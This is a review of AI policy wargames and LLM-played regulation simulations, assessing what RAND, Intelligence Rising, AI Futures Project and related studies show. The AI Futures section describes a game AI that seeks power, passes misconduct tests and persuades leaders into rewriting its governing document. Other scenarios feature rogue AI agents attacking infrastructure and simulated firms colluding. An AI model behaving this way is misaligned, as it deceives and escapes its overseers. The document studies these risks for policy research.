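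Companies in the games promised safety and then gave it low priority. The race models predict this when nobody punishes a broken promise, and OpenAI's treatment of its team on superintelligent AI is a real example. OpenAI dissolved that team only near the end of the period the study covers, so most players can't have been copying it. The finding gives regulators a reason to check how much staff and computing power a company gives to safety, as well as its published intentions. They can't use it to estimate the gap between promises and spending in a real company, because players divide a budget without answering to shareholders or safety staff.

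In the game, cooperation usually needed government action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider international cooperation crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, but they found that companies' interests were hard to align with national ones. For example, a company may want to sell its model abroad when its government wants to keep the model at home. The game probably makes government action look easier than it is, because a player running a country can agree to a treaty in a few minutes, while a real president may need a legislature's approval and may lose the next election.

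In wargames, supply shocks slowed AI development without stopping it. Similarly, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of American chip controls. But in a wargame, the rules or the facilitator determine how much losing chips slows a team down. The finding therefore reflects what designers and facilitators considered plausible, and the Chinese case is better evidence for the same conclusion.

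Some groups played with a "policy tree", which modeled regulation more directly than the other games did, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those games out of their analysis. This makes the remaining games more alike, but it also means that the finding about late policy comes from games that modeled regulation less directly. Players who could see a set of possible laws might have passed some of them earlier.

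The facilitators could compare the two versions by recording the turn in which a government first imposed a binding rule. If governments acted much earlier with the policy tree, the design of the other games would partly explain the delay in them. Players given a list of laws may pass one just because it is listed, so the comparison would still need care.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises leave out most of the race and begin with an emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In most of the American exercises that RAND has written up, the participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. The facilitator plays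 the national security adviser.

An expert briefs the players. They discuss options from their fictional staff, then recommend a response to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. They then look back at their first recommendation. In some runs they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it.

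By October 2025, RAND had run nine such scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the programme. At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds of runs.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to the race with China. Six groups learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that its own system had already reached AGI and asked for direct government support on that basis.

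Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers. They also considered giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how far to go. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

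The same disagreement appears in RAND's mathematical model of the race, where a country's best choice depends on how much it gains by coming first and how much danger racing adds. The players could not measure either, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who already expected a lasting advantage favoured a response so fast that officials would have to bypass normal procedures.

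In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

Four groups, totaling 50 players, faced this crisis in 2025. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last group had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the group before it.

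In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they thought the attack would be an act of war, and the United States would have to deter further Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. The players didn't think the United States could both deter China and get its help, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

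Some of the players' ideas would require new regulation before a crisis. Players in all four groups wanted the government to be able to shut down particular robots, vehicles and other connected machines. Some suggested building a physical switch into each machine, since an attacker that controlled the software might disable any other kind of switch. In two groups, players who discussed such switches raised concerns about security and civil rights, and about whether so many companies could work together. Many of the machines would also come from foreign manufacturers.

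Two groups disagreed about what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten more exercises, with 119 participants. They faced a pandemic that began when an AI-designed virus was accidentally released, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. One of the main disputes was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Players also disagreed about whether AI makes biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely.

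Which policies would work depends on how much AI helps people make biological weapons. If it adds only a little to what a skilled biologist can already do, restricting models will prevent few attacks and may slow useful research. If it lets many more people make such weapons, watching known threats will miss most of the new ones. The players' highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks, which would help in both cases and requires no rule on AI developers.

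RAND Europe's exercises come closest to an ordinary problem of AI regulation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, one each with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

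The officials struggled to decide whether to act against the company. Doing so would damage a company they considered strategically important and mean admitting that the government had failed to supervise it. Under state direction, officials who have invested public money and their own reputations in a developer have a reason to be lenient with it, a weakness that is easy to miss when a government is choosing its regime.

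The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. The European Commission now has the power to examine real models of this kind, but it has few staff to do so. The officials saw public money as another source of leverage, because a government could require a developer to share information about risks as a condition of funding or a public contract.

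In the second turn, a competitor released a model with the same abilities, few safeguards and downloadable weights. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer now mattered much less, because criminals could use the other model. Officials considered hardening critical infrastructure, and they debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with potential adversaries. They also wanted to agree in advance on what counts as a national crisis, because they had spent much of their time arguing about whether they were in one.

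### Why advice in a crisis is weak evidence on regulation

In RAND's exercises, the second turn does not depend on what the players recommended in the first. A group that shuts down thousands of robots and a group that does nothing both learn a week later that AI agents have spread everywhere. The players can reconsider their advice as new facts arrive, but they never see its effects. RAND calls these tabletop exercises, but in this respect they are closer to decision games.

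No one plays a company subject to a new rule, either. A real company could respond to a rule on shutdown switches by raising prices, leaving the market, or designing a product that falls outside the rule. These responses determine much of how regulation affects AI development, but they take months or years, so a two-hour discussion about a single week can't cover them.

Starting a wargame with a disaster also distorts the comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs companies $1 billion a year and would prevent a $20 billion disaster that happens once every 50 years. On average it prevents $0.4 billion of damage a year, less than half its cost. But the rule looks like a bargain to officials in the exercise, because they see $1 billion spent to avoid a $20 billion loss but not the other 49 years, when companies pay and no disaster happens.

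A crisis can make people want less regulation as well as more. In Two Moonshots the threat was a Chinese lead, and players often wanted to relax energy rules. The type of emergency the designers choose can therefore push players toward stricter or looser rules.

RAND's questions also influence the answers. Smith and colleagues set out to identify the issues that players found most important and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. Note-takers listened for these, and analysts compiled them into lists. Almost any group in the players' position would ask for better information and a plan, so their requests are weak evidence that a particular disclosure law would help.

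Before RAND's exercises began, Smith and colleagues already thought it unlikely that the US government could deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expected policy to develop through crises instead. That may well be right, and it is consistent with the late policymaking in Intelligence Rising. But an exercise that starts after prevention has failed can't test whether a rule would have prevented the crisis.

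These exercises give better evidence about gaps in a government's preparations. If officials from several agencies don't know who can order a shutdown, the government can investigate that without waiting for a controlled experiment. Smith and colleagues plan runs that give players some of the capabilities earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to trace an attack. If RAND assigned groups to those runs at random and kept the scenario fixed, it could measure whether better information makes a military response to China less likely. It made small changes to the scenario between the first four runs.

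A similar experiment could test a disclosure rule. Half the groups could receive a registry of companies that operate large numbers of AI agents, while the other half faced the same attack without it. The experiment would measure only how officials use the registry, not what the rule costs companies or whether they report honestly.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a wargame in which players can change what happens over a longer period. The players represent the American and Chinese governments, the leading developers, the AI safety community and Europe. Another player controls the AI systems and draws their goals at random. These goals may be good for humans, bad for them or a mixture, so the other players have to decide how far to trust the AI they are using.

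A participant in two of these exercises reported that the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organizers expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, while the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to.

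The proposed explanation for the difference is bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could probably win the race, though at some risk of losing control to AI. China was therefore glad to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support a Chinese counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, it was China that wanted a pause, and it had nothing comparable to offer.

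A calculation shows why it matters which country sees the danger. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100, and a race carries a 20 percent chance that AI takes over and both the United States and China get nothing. If AI doesn't take over, the United States has a 90 percent chance of getting the benefits and China 10 percent. A pause removes the risk of a takeover and lets the two countries divide the 100 however they like. A government that ignores this risk expects more from racing than one that takes it into account. For the United States the difference is 90 rather than 72, and for China it is 10 rather than 8.

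| Who sees the danger | What the US expects from racing | What China expects from racing | Extra value that a pause can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 10 | 100 − 82 = 18 |
| Only China | 90 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 100 − 98 = 2 |

With these invented numbers, the two countries have 18 to share if the leader is worried, but only 2 if the follower is. The second game was harder still, because the Chinese government also considered American dominance unacceptable and would not have settled for the small share the United States might have offered.

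These two games come closest to varying a policy while keeping the exercise the same. But with only two games, the different outcomes could be due to chance. If humans and AIs each won half the time whatever the governments did, humans would still win the first game and AIs the second one time in four.

The AI's goals may also have differed between the two games, because they are drawn afresh each time. In the second game, the AI badly wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. If the AI in the first game had safer goals, the humans might have won even without a pause. The players may also have differed in skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, though it had little time because the second game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

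The governments also differed more in character than in law. The first American government was committed to a pause from the start and was unusually good at achieving one. The game is therefore weak evidence of whether a more typical government would adopt such a policy or manage to enforce it. Two Moonshots is a useful contrast because its players were free to choose and some wanted to accelerate.

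In the second game, American developers tested their AI for extreme misconduct. It passed because its ethical limits kept it from such acts, but the tests did not measure its tendency to seek power. A regulator relying on the same tests would have approved the model. The participant who described the game doubted that good tests for power-seeking or persuasion exist.

Persuasion mattered because leaders came to rely on AI advisers. The AI used disputes between humans to advance its own goals, and humans under its influence could rewrite the document that set out how it should behave. A developer might therefore comply with a rule requiring such a document while the AI gradually changed what the document required. The participant was unsure whether real systems will be this persuasive, and a wargame designer could vary that assumption.

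During a power struggle inside one American company, physical control of the computers also became important, because whoever had it could write the AI's standing instructions. The AI would follow these instructions unless they conflicted with higher principles such as human rights. Rules on a model's training or release would not determine who may write them.

At another point, missiles destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan, the source of most new AI chips, more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 5 a month, or 5 percent. If strikes destroy 80 units, the same monthly output equals 25 percent of what remains. Export controls on new chips would then have a much greater effect, at least until the world had rebuilt its stock. This is another reason a supply shock might slow AI without stopping it, as in Intelligence Rising.

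### Do the three programmes support each other?

All three programmes suggest that governments will struggle if they wait for a crisis before working out their policy. Governments in Intelligence Rising reacted late, RAND's players lacked information and plans, and China in the AI Futures exercise ran out of time. Cooperation between rival countries also mattered in all three. Players in every Robot Insurgency group wanted China's help against the rogue AI, and the American-led pause was decisive in the first AI Futures game.

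This agreement would be stronger evidence if the programmes had started from different assumptions. They all concentrate on fast progress and severe danger, and the United States and China are the main rivals in most of their scenarios. If the designers make AI dangerous to everyone and let no country control it alone, cooperation will look valuable in any well-played game. Cooperation could matter much less if progress is slow and most harm comes from faulty hiring software or fraud, the kind of harm many existing AI rules address.

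The players have similar backgrounds too. Intelligence Rising found most of its groups by word of mouth, and RAND invited some players whom AI policy specialists had recommended. The same people may have played in more than one programme. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Smith and colleagues describe their players only by type of job and the AI Futures Project keeps identities confidential. Even players who never met may have read the same books and forecasts.

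Donors could also affect which questions researchers have the money to study. Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of research on catastrophic AI risks, were among the donors who supported RAND's work on Robot Insurgency. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but a donor more worried about monopoly or lost jobs might have paid for different games.

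These objections weaken the finding about late policy less than they weaken the finding about cooperation. Late policy appears in games with quite different rules, and real legislatures have often been slow to regulate AI. But each programme's design could also produce this result. Intelligence Rising limits policy actions to two, RAND's games begin after something has gone wrong, and the second AI Futures game started only nine months before superintelligence. Designers could tell these explanations apart by starting some games several years earlier, with a disclosure or licensing law already in force, and recruiting half of the players from outside the AI policy community.

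## Simulations with language models as players

Every change to a wargame's design requires dozens more games, and experts have little time to play them. Some researchers therefore have language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play instead. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) simulated a tabletop exercise about an AI failure. The exercise takes a small group of people 20 minutes or more, but the simulation finished in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. Comparing three regimes requires 126 games, which a computer could play in less than a week even if each full policy game took an hour.

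### How an automated game works

Hogan and Brennen's software, Snow Globe, copies the steps of a game with human players. The designer writes a prompt for each player that describes its role, such as a company deciding whether to release a model before its rival does. The program sends each player the history of the game and prompts it for its next move. Players can have secrets if each receives its own incomplete history.

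Another copy of the model acts as facilitator, taking all the plans and writing an account of what happens over the next month. The instruction "Include unexpected consequences" makes it add events that nobody planned. This account becomes part of the history, and the next turn begins. After the last turn, the model answers questions about the record, such as whether the company consulted a lawyer, and researchers can turn the answers into scores. To compare regimes, they would change only the description of the law.

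Hogan and Brennen found that the adjudicating model sometimes repeats itself or invents plans that no player made. Assumptions from its training text can also shape the outcomes, as a human facilitator's beliefs can. Many researchers avoid this problem by calculating outcomes with a fixed formula.

### Regulators, developers and users

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this kind. One language model plays a user, a developer and a regulator, who cannot communicate with one another. The user adopts an AI product or refuses it, the developer complies with safety rules or breaks them, and the regulator is strict or lenient.

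A user gains 4 from a safe product, and either gains 0.8 or loses 0.4 from an unsafe one, depending on the game. The developer gains 4 if the user adopts the product, loses 0.5 if it complies with the rules, and loses 1.5 if it breaks them under a strict regulator. The regulator also gains 4 from adoption, for example through taxes. It loses 0.5 or 5 by being strict. Punishing a developer loses it another 0.5 but brings a reward that varies between games.

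In half of the set-ups, the user's trust is conditional, meaning the user adopts the product only if the regulator has a reputation for strictness. The table shows what the developer and the regulator earn when strictness costs 0.5 and the user is willing to adopt.

| Developer | Regulator | Earnings if trust is unconditional (developer, regulator) | Earnings if trust is conditional (developer, regulator) |
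|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Strict | 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| Complies | Lenient | 3.5 and 4 | −0.5 and 0 |
| Breaks rules | Strict | 2.5 and 3 + reward | 2.5 and 3 + reward |
| Breaks rules | Lenient | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

With unconditional trust and a reward below 1, the regulator always earns more by being lenient, and the developer then breaks the rules because doing so earns it 4 instead of 3.5. With conditional trust, a lenient regulator earns nothing, so it does better by being strict. The developer then complies because it earns 3.5 instead of 2.5. Conditional trust should therefore make both cooperate. But if being strict reduces the regulator's payoff by 5, a strict regulator ends up with -1 when the developer complies, so it becomes lenient and users stay away.

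Buscemi and colleagues ran the game with GPT-4o and with Mistral Large, for one round or for ten. They conclude that conditional trust tends to make developers and regulators cooperate less, the opposite of what the mathematics predicts when the cost of being strict is low. However, the two models gave different results. In one-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more cooperative, even when the cost of being strict was high. With Mistral Large, it led users to refuse the product, developers to break the rules and regulators to be lenient, even when that cost was low.

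Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among the players run by Mistral Large fell and then recovered. The paper's list of settings gives the number of rounds but not how many times each game was repeated, so it is hard to tell which smaller differences are due to chance.

A short description of one player's personality could also reverse the result. GPT-4o's players mostly cooperated in the one-round game with conditional trust and cheap enforcement. But when Buscemi and colleagues described, for example, the developer as aggressive or the user as risk-averse, the most common outcome was usually distrust and rule-breaking.

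The standard prompt isn't neutral either. *Media and responsible AI governance*, a 2025 companion study that adds media commentators to the game, prints its version of the prompt, in which a lenient regulator "trusts developers to regulate themselves, allowing faster progress", while a strict one requires checks "to ensure safety". A model may respond to these phrases as much as to the payoffs.

The study is therefore poor evidence on whether conditional trust would help in reality. The arithmetic shows more clearly that publishing regulators' records can improve safety only if regulators have the resources to be strict.

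### Changing the rules for simulated companies

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, varied the regime more systematically. Two companies, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of several products to make. They can raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the market between them. The experiment compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

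- With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs.
- A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement.
- Under enforcement, a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and applied penalties announced in advance. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs, or five out of 90.

The experiment used six pairings of models, three of which matched different models against each other, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. It supports the view that rules need enforcement, at least rules against collusion. The experiment is unusually relevant to markets where companies let AI agents set prices or output, because language models make the real decisions there instead of standing in for people. It is less informative about the executives who decide whether to release a frontier model.

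*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) studied a similar market and found that regulating only the largest company also brought its competitors closer to normal competition. But it ran each scenario only three times.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is closer to AI policy. It simulates 300 companies deciding over 300 days whether to buy AI services. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, makes every company's decisions. To generate realistic accidents, Yuan and colleagues had an AI agent do office tasks, such as cleaning up files, and converted its mistakes into financial losses. They ran the market three times with insurance against such losses and three times without, using matching random seeds.

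By the end, 84 percent of companies were using AI with insurance, compared with 75 percent without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.3 with insurance and 4.3 without it. Insurance increased adoption in all three pairs of runs, by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Part of this effect comes from the program's own rules. Before each decision, the model receives a summary of the company's past losses, and the program reduces the losses in that summary whenever an insurer pays a claim. This makes insured companies look safer by design. The simulation also leaves out moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. One test of its realism confirms that companies saw only three of the four AI vendors, but the program itself imposed that limit.

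The result makes it plausible that insurance would encourage cautious companies to adopt AI. The insurance here covers the companies that use AI, so the result doesn't test Weil's liability proposal, in which insurance would help developers pay for harm to strangers.

### Do the models behave like people?

The best-known comparison of language models with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), published at AIES, a peer-reviewed conference on AI and ethics. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised the American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

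GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. By this measure, the more capable models were not more like people. But a "match" only means that the difference was not statistically significant, so a model with erratic answers could match on more actions.

The models were worst at representing individuals. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. In simulated team discussions, the players agreed so readily that Lamparth and colleagues described the result as "farcical harmony".

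In Hogan and Brennen's simulation of two rival countries, the players' descriptions did affect the outcome. War broke out in one of 20 games between two "doves" and in 14 of 20 between two "hawks". But the doves' prompts told them to avoid war at all costs, so the result shows that a model can follow an order, which is easier than portraying how a cautious person would behave.

George Mason University ran a single game in December 2023, based on a similar Taiwan scenario. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) report that a human team threatened force and used cyberattacks, while GPT-4 tried to calm the crisis. The people playing China backed down against the human team but attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups when they faced GPT-4. The China team had overheard some of the human team's discussions, which may have affected its choices. Lamparth and colleagues, however, had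 found that models could be more aggressive than experts, so neither study supports a general rule about whether humans or models are more warlike.

GPT-4 suggested useful measures that the human team had missed, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The players said afterwards that they would have considered these measures and often adopted them. A model could similarly help a regulator list ways to get around a draft law.

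In a second George Mason game, in November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO military representatives in an Arctic crisis. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the players and outside experts on Russia recognized many of its tactics as Russian, such as actions it could plausibly deny. The experts found it too logical and measured because it never made nuclear threats or retaliated disproportionately. This was partly because the prompt penalized escalation. No human team played Russia in the same game, so the comparison relies on the experts' judgment.

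These games can't show how willing a company would be to break a safety rule. The models' failure to portray unusual people is more likely to carry over to simulations of AI regulation. This matters because a law's success may depend on the one reckless founder who would break it, even if nine other developers would obey. A simulation in which ten reasonable companies reach a consensus would not reveal that risk.

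*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with 341 people who had played the same game about AI development. The game is a variant of the race model in which only the winner risks losing everything, and that risk grows with the winner's share of unsafe rounds. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds, and how many of them played in the most cautious of four styles found among the people.

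| Player | Unsafe choices | Players with the cautious style |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fit none of the common patterns of play. The best predictor of a person's choice was the rival's previous move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk stated in the rules. A disclosure law that told companies what their rivals were doing might therefore change people's behaviour but hardly affect some of the models.

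People didn't follow the mathematical model either. It predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the human players showed no clear difference between these two conditions.

### Why more runs don't remove a bias

Suppose that real companies would break a safety promise 40 percent of the time, but a language model playing them does so only 20 percent of the time. After 100 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 12 to 28 percent. After 10,000 runs, it would be about 19.2 to 20.8 percent. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of the model's rate, but that rate is still half the real one.

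A bias that is the same under every regime would cancel out when researchers compared regimes. But GPT-5-nano plays so safely without a licensing law that adding one could hardly make it safer. A simulation with this model could therefore show no effect from licensing, even if licensing would restrain real companies.

Such habits can persist across very large samples. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models remained cooperative even when cooperating hurt them. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that a start-up also got very different results when it ran five simulated societies, each controlled by a different model.

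### Checks that would help

Researchers should first test whether a model can follow the game. Pham and colleagues put 685 questions about the race to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its moves could look sensible even when it was wrong about who was ahead. Newer and larger models would probably do much better, but the test is short enough to run on every model.

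Running the same comparison with models from several companies would show which results depend on a particular model. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of their training text is the same. For example, in the crisis Lamparth and colleagues simulated, all three models favored holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did.

Rewording the prompts is just as important. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated negotiations about American chip export controls. None of the 77 coalitions players proposed included both American and Chinese members. When the instructions asked players to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 did. In another test, players took an action in 6 percent of cases without a proposal from a partner and in 36 percent after a persuasive one. Listing the action as an option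 raised the figure to 40 percent. A researcher who mentions a treaty in the prompt may therefore be creating the demand for it.

Cases with known outcomes offer a tougher test, provided that they happened after the model's training data ended. Otherwise the model may remember the outcome. Le and colleagues asked models whether 99 bills had passed, and scored them by averaging their accuracy on bills that passed and their accuracy on bills that failed. Models that read only the text scored 80 percent, less than the 86 percent from a simple rule based on whether a bill was in the US Congress. Adding earlier events raised the models' score to 89 percent. A version with several cooperating agents reached 96 percent, but 64 percent of the bills predated the end of its models' training, so the models may have remembered some of the outcomes.

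Le and colleagues also found that one prompt covering every affected group predicted who would gain or lose from a policy better than separate role-playing agents did. Role-play greatly improved people's forecasts in Green's experiments, but this benefit may not extend to language models. However, the "correct" answers in Le and colleagues' test were themselves extracted from expert analyses by another model.

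A simulation of AI regulation could have a model trained before June 2026 play Apple and the European Commission in their dispute over Siri AI. One dispute would prove little, so researchers would need dozens, including some in which the company conceded. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) points to online communities as a larger source of test cases, since researchers have already measured the effects of real bans and moderation rules there.

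The most direct check is to have people play the same game under the same regimes. Researchers could run enough human games to measure one large effect, such as that of fines on how often companies keep a safety promise, and see whether it is similar when models play. If it is, they could use the models to explore nearby variations, such as larger fines, and then test the most surprising results with people. Similar results for fines would not justify trusting the models on a licensing treaty, which involves different players and choices.
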